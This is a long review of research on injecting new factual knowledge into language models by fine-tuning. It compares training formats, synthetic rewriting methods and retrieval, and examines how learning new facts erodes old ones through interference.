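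The researchers collected 126 facts about seven subjects in the news, including the 2024 Olympic Games, the EU's AI Act and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. They turned each fact into a training example for each of four tasks: answering a question, filling a blank, translating a French sentence into English, and converting a sentence into JSON, a format that stores information in labelled fields. They trained each model on only one task. The table gives the results and illustrates each task with an example about the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature. The last column shows the lowest and highest scores among Gemini 1.5 Flash and four small open models.

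| Task | Prompt | Response to learn | Direct questions, average | Broader questions, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature? | Han Kang | 48% | 21–30% |
| Blank | ____ won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature. | Han Kang | 32% | 8–24% |
| JSON | Han Kang won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature. | The same sentence, with fields for the person and date | 20% | 7–23% |
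| Translation | Han Kang a remporté le prix Nobel de littérature 2024. | Han Kang won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature. | 17% | 9–19% |

The direct questions tested the trained facts in new wording and shared only essential names with the training questions. Before training, most models answered 5–10% of them correctly and the larger ones about 15%, so translation and JSON conversion taught the models very little. The paper's abstract reports the 48% figure for questions and blanks together, but its results section reports it for questions alone.

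Jan and colleagues think the difference arises because answering a question or filling a blank requires a model to understand the content, while translation and JSON conversion only map one string onto another.

The training loss may offer a simpler explanation. In the translation and JSON tasks, the prompt already contains Han Kang's name, so the model can predict the response by copying and rearranging the prompt. It could do this before training, so the loss creates little pressure to store the fact. In the other two tasks, the prompt doesn't contain the name, and the loss falls only if the model learns to supply it from its weights. This explanation predicts the same division between the tasks without appealing to understanding, but it assumes that only the response counts toward the loss.

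The similarity between the training and test formats can account for the rest. Questions and fill-in-the-blank exercises both require recall, but only the questions look like the test, which may be why training on them led to scores 16 points higher. The gap between fill-in-the-blank exercises and translation is harder to explain by format, because neither task looks much like a direct question.

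Question-answer training had a smaller advantage on broader questions. Jan and colleagues paid people to write questions that required applying a fact in a wider context, then selected and refined one per fact. Models trained on question-answer pairs answered 21–30% of these correctly, compared with 45–61% of the direct questions. In some models, other formats did about as well. Phi-3.5-mini scored 24% after training on question-answer pairs and 23% after training on JSON conversion, and Gemma 3 4B did slightly better with blanks than with question-answer pairs. With 126 questions in each test, differences of a few points could be chance, but the drop from direct to broader questions after question-answer training was large in every model.

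Across four sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on question-answer pairs, accuracy on direct questions rose from 38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 72% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Even the largest model did much worse on the broader questions than on the direct ones.

### Memorized text that questions cannot reach

A model can memorize an article, with lower loss on every sentence, and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this problem in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch, which let them control all of the training data.

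Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. Each person's biography stated these facts in six sentences, always in the same order, and gave the person's name only in the first. After pretraining a model on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

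With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it could answer the training questions but got only 9.7% of the test questions right. Most of its correct test answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies. More training did not help, even when a model with 682 million parameters was trained on each biography 1,350 times. Neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA fixed the problem afterward.

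Changing the biographies did help:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To see what had changed inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each of the six facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had learned from one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had learned from five reworded and reordered biographies per person, a classifier could identify the employer before the text had stated any of the six facts.

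The first model had therefore learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences rather than from the person's name. It could continue a familiar biography, but a question contains only the name. When the order of the sentences varies, only the name always predicts the employer.

Zhao and colleagues' first experiment was similar. Gemini trained on a single version of each of the 259 articles for 40 epochs, until the loss had settled, and then answered 11% of the questions correctly. Their later experiments fit the pattern less well. Each article-trained model was given about 100 articles about the same entity, rewritten in several forms, but articles were still among the weakest formats, so rewording alone was evidently not enough. The order of the facts may have mattered more, since reordering helped more than rewording in the biographies.

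Other fine-tuning studies also found that a text needs rewording, though the amount varies. *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) describes the reliance on costly paraphrases as a common weakness of fine-tuning on plain text. Five biographies were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's small model, but Tang and colleagues found five synthetic texts per Wikipedia passage too few. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2% with five and improved with 27. Unlike the biographies, which cover a fixed list of six facts, a Wikipedia passage may contain content that the first few rewrites leave out.

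Question data can partly replace variation in the biographies. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on one biography per person, mixed with the questions about half of the people. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It first learned facts from the questions, then gradually linked them to the biographies of the same people, and after that became able to answer questions about people who appeared only in biographies.

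In the DKL experiment, questions about some chapters of a manual barely helped with the others, so a developer can't assume from Allen-Zhu and Li's result that questions about half of a document will be enough. The people in their data all had the same six attributes, so a question about one person's university showed the model how to look up anyone's. Chapters of a manual rarely have such a regular structure.

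Training on varied text about some subjects can also improve a model's recall of others that are covered less well. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five reworded and reordered biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. The model had apparently learned to attach facts to names in general.

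By that reasoning, a commercial model should benefit from having been trained on many descriptions of real celebrities, but Gemini's 11% suggests that this benefit doesn't carry over reliably to later fine-tuning. In the biography experiments, the celebrity biographies were part of the same pretraining run as the other biographies and had a similar form. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model still had trouble answering questions about the other people.

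### Harder facts, and more of them

The type of fact, as well as its format, contributed to Gemini's poor result on recent events. Numerical facts were consistently harder to learn than categorical ones, such as which fossils tend to occur together. Emotional facts, such as how a baker feels when her dough rises, were usually at least as easy to learn as categorical ones. The difficulty with numbers was especially clear when models trained on articles had to fill in blanks in those articles.

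The wrong numbers were usually plausible in size but not close to the correct ones. One model, trained on the fact that a legal campaign received donations from 578 people, gave the number as 912. Zhao and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the gap. Guessing may contribute, because a model that has learned nothing about a baker could still guess that she enjoys seeing her dough rise, but it has almost no chance of guessing 578. Weather and sports articles are full of numbers, which would have made the questions about 2024 harder than average.

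Models learned facts about real entities roughly as easily as facts about invented ones or about a persona they were to adopt. The tone experiment's success was therefore not due merely to its teaching the model about its own behaviour. The persona models were trained only on role-play questions, so this comparison covers fewer formats than the others.

The number of facts mattered a great deal. Accuracy fell from 20 facts to 200 and again to 4,000, although Zhao and colleagues increased the amount of training data and the number of epochs in proportion. They describe the fall as roughly a power law:

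`A(N) = c N^(−b)`

Here A is the accuracy, N is the number of facts, and c and b are positive constants that differ between tests. Under this rule, multiplying the number of facts by ten always multiplies the accuracy by the same fraction. For example, a model that scored 80% with 20 facts and 60% with 200 would score about 41% with 4,000.

A mismatch in format cannot explain the decline, because the comparison used the training format that most resembled each test. But three points are weak evidence for a power law, and two of them come from single runs. The larger sets also covered more entities, from one in the 20-fact set to 200 in the 4,000-fact set. The model therefore had more facts to store and more names to keep apart, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

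A lack of capacity in the whole model is an unlikely cause. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even at a generous 100 bits per fact, 4,000 facts would need 400,000 bits, the capacity of about 200,000 parameters.

The LoRA addition is much smaller than the model, but by this estimate it should also be large enough to hold the facts. At rank 16, the additions to only two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 contain more than 260,000 numbers. However, the estimate comes from models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning may use parameters less efficiently. Figuerola Hurtado's small Gemma model did recover some of its lost accuracy when the rank doubled. Another possible cause is interference, where updates that store facts about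 one entity disturb those already stored about another. If so, splitting a large collection among several LoRA additions, as Mecklenburg and colleagues did with their sporting events, could preserve accuracy, as long as the developer can send each question to the right one.

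## Teaching Llama 2 recent news from a small set of documents

Zhao and colleagues could control how often each fact appeared in training because they invented the facts. A developer with a folder of news articles has no list of facts, and each article usually states a fact only once. The simplest approach is to train on the articles as they are.

In December 2023, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* tested whether fine-tuning could teach models about events after their training cutoffs. Training Llama 2 on text about the events, without paraphrases, lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them from 35.3% to 21.9%. Accuracy rose as the researchers added paraphrases of the text, up to ten, but remained lower than with retrieval.

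### 117 articles, rewritten up to 40 times

In August 2025, Hugo Abonizio and three colleagues in Brazil published *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, whose knowledge cutoff is September 2022, and world news articles from 2023 and 2024. After they dropped articles too long for the model's context window, 117 remained. GPT-4o had written four question-answer pairs about each one, which gave 468 test questions, and a judge model graded Llama's answers.

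Abonizio and colleagues trained all their models for two epochs in batches of 8, computing the loss on every token. The learning rate rose to 0.00005 during the first epoch and fell during the second. Training on the original articles alone took about 30 updates. For the other models, they kept the originals and added 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds of generated variations. They plot the accuracies without listing the numbers, but the order of the methods is clear.

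| Training text | What the generator added | Accuracy on the news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles alone | Nothing | Modest improvement over the untrained model |
| Instruction pre-training | Tasks based on each article, written by a model built for this | About the same as articles alone |
| Paraphrases | Rewrites of similar length, all from one prompt | Rose steadily, approaching retrieval of short passages |
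| Three styles | A version simple enough for a toddler, one like Wikipedia and one in terse, difficult prose | About the same as paraphrases |
| Three styles and questions | The same three styles, plus question-answer pairs | Rose steadily to about the level of retrieving whole articles |

The retrieval system ranked articles by the words they shared with the question. The original Llama 2 did almost as well with the top-ranked article in its prompt as with the correct article. Its accuracy was much lower when the system supplied the five best 512-token passages instead. The search was fairly easy because it covered only 117 articles and the questions came from them.

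The best fine-tuned model scored only a few points below the original model when the original was given the correct article in its prompt. This is far better than the 2023 result, but it took a lot of rewriting to teach a few hundred facts. Abonizio and colleagues say that a model should need only one or two versions of a small piece of information to learn it, rather than 20.

### Where the best result came from

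Abonizio and colleagues attribute the best method's lead over paraphrasing to its use of several prompts instead of one. However, the three styles that don't use questions did no better than paraphrases from a single prompt, so most of the lead must have come from the question-answer pairs. Leaving out the three styles also gave better results than leaving out the pairs.

The pairs may have helped partly because they resembled the test. GPT-4o wrote both, and although the researchers checked that no training pair also appeared in the test, similar questions could remain. They repeated the experiment with Llama 2 writing its own training text. Leaving out the questions then reduced accuracy less, and pairs alone no longer did better than the three styles. This would be expected if GPT-4o's questions had resembled the test, but GPT-4o may also have written better questions or covered more of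 each article. Abonizio and colleagues consider the version without questions a safer guide to real use.

Llama 2's simple paraphrases were as good as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's training data might have covered some of the events, allowing it to add details missing from the articles, whereas Llama 2 had only the articles. The gain from paraphrases therefore did not depend on extra knowledge from a stronger model.

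*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) deals with resemblance through the design of its training set. Four language models rewrote 178 official clinical guidelines, expanding 5.4 million tokens to about 70 million, but wrote question-answer pairs for only 89 of them. The trained model can learn from those 89 how to answer such questions, and a test on the other 89 shows whether it can answer questions about facts it has seen only in prose.

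### One fact at a time

In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting whole documents worked much less well. They invented 23 companies and had GPT-4o write an encyclopaedia-style profile, a product catalogue and a quarterly financial report for each. The test had 690 questions, 30 per company.

The paper's own method, also called Knowledge-Instruct, breaks documents into separate facts. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, lists the people, places and other entities in a document and extracts the facts about each one, with follow-up requests for any it missed. The method then adds the entity's name to any fact that lacks it, removes duplicates and writes paraphrases. A template turns each statement into a chat example. The user might ask for a fact about Mia Hawthorne, and the response says she is her company's chief innovation officer. Unlike the question in an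 ordinary question-answer pair, the request doesn't specify which fact to give.

Ovadia and colleagues compared this with training on documents, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested EntiGraph, which generates text about how two or three entities in a document relate to one another.

| Training text | Invented companies | Little-read Wikipedia pages | Questions spanning several news articles |
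|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% | 22.4% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| 100 rewrites of each document | 17.7% | 49.2% | 41.2% |
| EntiGraph | 53.5% | 73.4% | 50.6% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8% | 76.8% | 56.5% |

The 17.7% figure for rewritten documents is surprisingly low, because the rewrites came from ten different prompts and outnumbered those in the Llama 2 experiment. The material was probably harder, since catalogues and financial reports contain many numbers, which Zhao and colleagues found especially difficult to teach. The learning rate was also only a fifth of the one Abonizio and colleagues used.

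The training procedures also differed. After training on documents, Ovadia and colleagues added a second stage with 10,000 general instructions to restore the model's conversational skills. For EntiGraph, this stage restored the model's ability to follow instructions but considerably lowered its score on the companies. Knowledge-Instruct avoided this problem by mixing general instructions with the new facts in one stage. The researchers also did not match the amount of text across methods, so the gap between 17.7% and 81.8% does not reflect format alone.

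Format may still explain part of the result. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models tied facts to the preceding sentences instead of to names. In a Knowledge-Instruct example, almost nothing comes before the fact except the name, so the model has to learn to produce the fact from the name. Ovadia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their method also needed few paraphrases, since accuracy levelled off at about three per fact. The actual number of wordings was somewhat higher because the same fact can appear under several entities. For example, the founding of QuantumQuirkySprouts Labs appears under both the company and its founder.

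The extraction missed few facts. GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the company questions correctly with the full document in its prompt and 95.5% with only the extracted facts. Listing the facts first prevented large gaps, as it did in the fact-based question sets for GPT-4.

### Comparing methods at equal token counts

By 2026, researchers had several elaborate systems for generating training text, but had often tested them with different amounts of it. Tang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, compared them at equal token counts in March 2026. Their own method, SPA, uses seven fixed prompts, which ask a language model to:

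- explain the key concepts in a passage
- draw a mind map of it
- list its implications
- write questions that require critical thinking
- turn it into a case study
- write a discussion between two readers
- explain it as a teacher would

Each prompt produces the same share of the training text. For the 200 Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the text and then trained on it.

Accuracy was 58.2% with the five texts per passage that SEAL originally produced, and 70.7% when Tang and colleagues raised the number to 27. Their own prompts did slightly worse than SEAL with the smallest sets but overtook it at around 27 texts. A comparison at five texts would therefore have favoured SEAL, although it was much weaker at larger scales.

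The next table compares the methods at 120 million tokens, or about 3,200 texts per passage. The last column shows how many times smaller a standard compression program made a sample of each method's texts. A higher number means more repetition.

| Method | How the generator works | Accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Reinforcement learning trains it to write text that raises the target's score | 74.2% | 19.2 |
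| Rephrasing | It follows one fixed prompt | 86.9% | 5.1 |
| Question-answer pairs | It follows one fixed prompt | 89.6% | 9.0 |
| Active Reading | It devises study strategies for each document, then applies them | 90.3% | 4.2 |
| SPA | It follows seven fixed prompts | 91.3% | 4.4 |

A fixed prompt gives a different text each time because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and prompts for a case study and a dialogue lead to very different texts. SEAL's generator had instead learned to write a few texts that suited a small training budget, so thousands more of the same kind added little.

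Active Reading doesn't have this problem, but it relies on the generator to produce good strategies. Tang and colleagues tested this on five long documents by training a separate model on the text from each strategy. Many strategies left the model no better, or only slightly better, than before training. The seven fixed prompts had a higher average on all five documents. People chose those prompts in advance, drawing on research into how humans learn, so SPA replaces an automatic search for strategies with human judgement.

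SPA led Active Reading by one point on the 974 Wikipedia questions, which could be chance. Its lead was much clearer on multiple-choice questions about 265 long documents, where SPA scored 57.0% and Active Reading 51.8%, both using text generated by gpt-oss-120b. EntiGraph scored 56.2% using text from GPT-4-Turbo, which cost about 50 times as much to run.

The scores cannot be compared with those in other papers, even on the same benchmark. On MultiHop-RAG, the set of questions spanning several news articles, Tang and colleagues measured a score of 73.2% for Llama 3 8B before any training. Ovadia and colleagues measured 22.4% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also before any training. The two teams used different prompts and grading methods.

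### More text, more wordings or more kinds of text

Adding variations to a training set usually increases the number of tokens and wordings, and sometimes the number of text types. In the Llama 2 experiment, all three could change together. With 40 paraphrases per article, two epochs took about 1,200 updates, compared with about 30 for the articles alone. Abonizio and colleagues did not report a model trained on the original articles for 1,200 updates, so their rising curves don't prove that the new wordings caused the improvement. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the paraphrase sets contained the fewest tokens.

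SPA's experiments better isolate the effect of the kind of text. With the amount of text fixed at 22 million tokens, models trained on text from a single prompt scored between 79.0% (key concepts) and 85.5% (implications). All seven prompts together gave 87.7%, while just two of them, implications and critical-thinking questions, gave 88.2%, so the other five added nothing measurable on the test questions. As Tang and colleagues removed prompts one at a time, the score rose and fell by up to three points with no clear pattern, which suggests that differences smaller than that mean little.

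Choosing a good kind of text therefore mattered about as much as mixing several kinds. The best choice may also depend on the material, since the two-prompt combination did slightly worse than the full set on the long documents (51.5% vs. 52.3%).

Keeping the seven prompts and increasing the budget from 22 million to 120 million tokens raised accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. The extra text also contained new wordings, which may explain some of the gain. SEAL's result suggests that the wordings were important, because its 120 million tokens of repetitive text led to a lower score (74.2%) than 22 million tokens from the weakest of the seven prompts (79.0%). But SEAL's text may also have been worse in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

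Repetition, as measured by compression, is also an imperfect predictor of accuracy. Question-answer pairs were more repetitive than rephrased passages, partly because they share a fixed format, but they gave higher accuracy. Active Reading produced the most varied text but did not get the highest score.

A cleaner design would generate a large pool of texts, then train one model on the whole pool once and another on a small part of it many times. Both models would train on the same number of tokens and the same kinds of text, and only the number of wordings would differ. Lee and colleagues came close to this design when they compared repetition with paraphrases, and their result depended on the batch size.

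A developer can also change how the model learns from existing text. Distillation changes the training objective, while *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts random tokens in the text before the word the model must predict. On the Companies dataset, corrupting tokens raised accuracy to 26.8% with only the original documents, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on a dataset expanded by rephrasing to nine times the size.

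The corruption makes it harder for the model to rely on the exact words that come before a fact. Rewording may help at least partly for the same reason, which would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's findings on biographies. Combining corruption with synthetic text brought further gains, so corruption does not fully replace rewording.

### What the model loses as the training text grows

Abonizio and colleagues also gave each version of Llama 2 seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and reading. A small amount of training on news raised the average score above the original model's, but the average tended to fall as the number of training tokens grew. The paraphrase models' average stayed about the same, but they had also trained on the least text. Instruction pre-training lowered the average most, and it had also taught the model almost no news.

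Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the early rise occurred because brief training on articles moved Llama 2 back towards its original text-predicting behaviour. The test program compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, which may favour models that continue text over models trained to chat. The rise therefore probably doesn't mean that the news articles improved the model's knowledge of school science.

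Retrieval lowered the scores more than any of the fine-tuning methods except instruction pre-training. The researchers had placed the best-matching news text before every test question, even though none of it was relevant. A practical system could leave the text out when it finds no good match. The harm also ends once the text is removed from the prompt, whereas a change to the weights can affect every answer.

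Results from Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the seven tests may have missed some of the damage. They trained Llama 3.1 on the MultiHop-RAG articles and then gave it nine tests. The table shows the results of four tests and the average of all nine.

| Test | Before training | General instructions only | Original articles, then general instructions | Knowledge-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.8% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
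| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.0% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 77.6% | 75.6% | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult academic questions) | 33.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% | 35.3% |
| Average of nine tests | 61.0% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 63.9% |

Training on articles lowered the average score by less than one point, but it lowered the arithmetic score by 12 points and the score on difficult academic questions by 11. Abonizio and colleagues used seven tests, including five of these nine. The article-trained model improved on four of those five and barely changed on the other. The seven tests include no arithmetic, so Abonizio and colleagues could have missed a similar loss in Llama 2.

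Larger amounts of synthetic text can clearly lower even the average. After training on 11 million tokens about the Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B's average on four general tests stayed at about 61%. After training on 455 million tokens about the long documents, Llama 3 8B's average fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 62.3% to 56.0%. The models and sources differ, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. EntiGraph and Active Reading led to similar losses. Tang and colleagues did not use the usual remedy, replay, which mixes general text into the training data, because they wanted to compare the synthetic texts directly.

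Knowledge-Instruct preserved arithmetic and academic reasoning much better than training on articles did, but the model still lost some older knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1's score fell from 70.1% to 67.0% after Knowledge-Instruct and to 68.0% after training on the original articles. Training on general instructions alone lowered the score to 69.0%, so the new facts or the way the model learned them probably account for most of the loss after Knowledge-Instruct.

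## What learning new facts does to the facts a model already had

Llama 3.1 scored a few points lower on general knowledge after Ovadia and colleagues taught it the facts in a set of news articles. The new facts may explain little of such a loss, because fine-tuning also changes the style of a model's answers. To isolate the effect of new facts, an experimenter has to keep the amount and form of the training data fixed and vary only how much of it is new to the model.

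Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning, which is narrower than the usual meaning of any false statement that a model presents as fact.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knew them

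The questions came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered 12 relations, such as where a person was born. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token and 16 generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers for each question to place the fact in one of four categories.

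| Category | Most probable answers | Random answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not used | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
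| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Every training set contained 6,142 question-answer pairs with the same mix of relations, and the share of Unknown facts ranged from 0 to 100%. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model could not learn the test answers from training. Lower test accuracy therefore meant that the model had become worse at producing facts it already had.

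Gekhman and colleagues updated all the model's weights for 50 epochs, by which time it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy with early stopping, which means using the version of the model from the epoch when it scored best on separate validation questions, usually between the 5th and the 10th.

### Early stopping and full training

PaLM learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Training without the Unknown examples gave nearly the same test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, the Unknown examples had clearly lowered test accuracy, and the drop grew with their share of the training set.

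| Training set | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Half known, half Unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |

These scores are low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown to the model from the start. The damage is clearer on the HighlyKnown test questions. The model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of these questions correctly at the early-stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

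Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results from all epochs and training sets:

`Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U`

K and U are the known and Unknown examples the model had learned so far, as fractions of the training set. Learning an Unknown example therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

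Early stopping protects the old facts by ending training before the model has learned the new ones. This works well for a developer who wants to teach a task and doesn't need the new facts in the training data, but it is nearly useless for knowledge injection. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set has the same drawback.

### From one new fact to 3,000

Pletenev and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, varied the number of new facts instead of their share of the training data. Their 21,036 questions came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They sorted the facts into three categories similar to Gekhman and colleagues' and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1 to 3,000 facts it did not know. They trained for ten epochs with LoRA at rank 1, adapting only the MLP layers.

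In the table, a fact moves down if the model gets it right less often than before training, for example sometimes instead of always. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

| New facts | New facts learned | Facts that moved up | Facts that moved down | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
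| 10 | 100% | 2.1% | 24.5% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 6.7% | 17.2% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

The model learned almost all the facts it was trained on, but the test was the easiest kind because it repeated the training questions. At every dataset size, more facts moved down than up. The two numbers were nearly equal at 3,000, but most of the facts that moved up there were probably the trained ones, which the test included.

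Learning ten new facts harmed old ones more than learning 500 did, and also lowered the MMLU score more. A smaller experiment with Mistral 7B showed a similar drop between one fact and ten, then a slight recovery at 100.

Pletenev and colleagues then added one or ten extra training examples for each new fact, either paraphrases or facts the model already knew. Adding one known fact per new fact reduced the share of facts that moved down at five of the six dataset sizes, by 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. With 3,000 new facts and ten known facts for each, only 14.9% moved down, but the model learned just 48% of the new facts, so some of the protection came from learning less, as with early stopping.

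Adding paraphrases had almost the opposite effect. With ten for each new fact, the model learned 99% of the 3,000 new facts, but its MMLU score fell to 44.1%. Ten paraphrases per fact also increased the share of facts that moved down at five of the six sizes. On TruthfulQA, however, models trained with paraphrases usually scored higher than those trained on the new facts alone, while adding known facts often lowered the score.

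Adding ten examples per fact also made the training set eleven times as large, and the learning rate of 0.001 was high for fine-tuning. These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of the added examples' content from the effect of more training. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the size of the training set constant.

### Fewer refusals and a few favourite answers

Before training, Llama declined to answer about 15% of the questions (3,189), with phrases such as "I cannot verify". Training on a single fact cut the refusals to 758, and training on ten or more almost eliminated them. When asked where John Bigger died, for example, the original model declined to answer, but a trained model answered "London". Every training example gave an answer, so the training rewarded only answers.

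Some models also began to give the same answer to unrelated questions. Across ten rounds of testing, the number of different answers fell from 48,136 for the original model to 22,804 after training on ten facts. "Alençon", the name of a French town, appeared 9,393 times in the models most affected, while the original model's most common answer, "Animalia", appeared 661 times. Pletenev and colleagues found this problem mainly in models trained on very few examples, most of them new facts.

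Most of the overrepresented answers did not come from the training data. In the run with ten new facts and no additions, the model replaced the correct answer with an overrepresented one for 29% of the HighlyKnown facts that became Unknown, and with an answer from the training set for only 4%. In the run with 500 new facts and one known fact added for each, the figures were 1% and 23%.

In that larger run, 81% of the lost facts involved the same broad types of subject or answer as the trained facts. This may not mean that new facts damage related ones, because 500 training facts would cover most of the common types anyway, and Pletenev and colleagues did not report what share to expect by chance.

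### Guessing or interference

The model may lose old facts because it learns to guess. Each Unknown example trains it to give an answer that nothing in its earlier training supports, and this guessing could spread to questions it used to answer correctly. The new facts may also interfere with old ones that depend on the same weights.

Gekhman and colleagues favoured guessing as the explanation because accuracy also fell on seven relations absent from the training data. Learning where places are located, for instance, could make the model worse at identifying a company's founder. The drop was up to 6 points on these relations, compared with up to 14 on the trained ones.

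They also replaced the answers to the Unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the test questions the model answered was then 61.8% both at early stopping and after full training. This result fits both explanations, because the relabelled examples no longer train the model to guess and also contain no new facts for it to store. The model answered only 56–59% of the questions, and it gave fewer correct answers in total than a model trained on the original labels, but also far fewer wrong ones.

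A better test varies how closely the new subjects resemble old ones, while keeping the number of new facts and the form of the training the same. The harm should grow with the resemblance if interference is the cause, but change little if guessing is. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

In one experiment, the model was taught which country each of up to a million invented places was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on old facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with identifiers.

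Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, with 1 as the maximum. Then they trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
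| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, and the million harmless identifiers also count against the idea that the model had simply run out of room. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory in which each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by:

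`Δs_y = η [u_y · (u_new − ū)] (k_new · k_old)`

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector of the new answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the new and old subjects overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. The old fact is lost if enough such changes push "Greece" above "Italy".

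There is only weak evidence that a model first loses the facts it holds less firmly, as this account predicts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) included a small study of 43 gene-related terms that a model had already matched to the correct identifiers. The strength of the earlier knowledge did not predict which matches the model would lose. The only predictor was whether a term appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the model was much less likely to lose the matches for terms that did.

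Guessing also remains a possible explanation if the model learns to guess only about subjects that look like those in its training data. This habit, too, would spread to Milan more easily from Bergadena than from an identifier. Interference between facts also doesn't readily explain why Llama stopped refusing after only ten examples. Most likely, interference causes much of the loss of old facts, while training on questions that always have answers removes the refusals.

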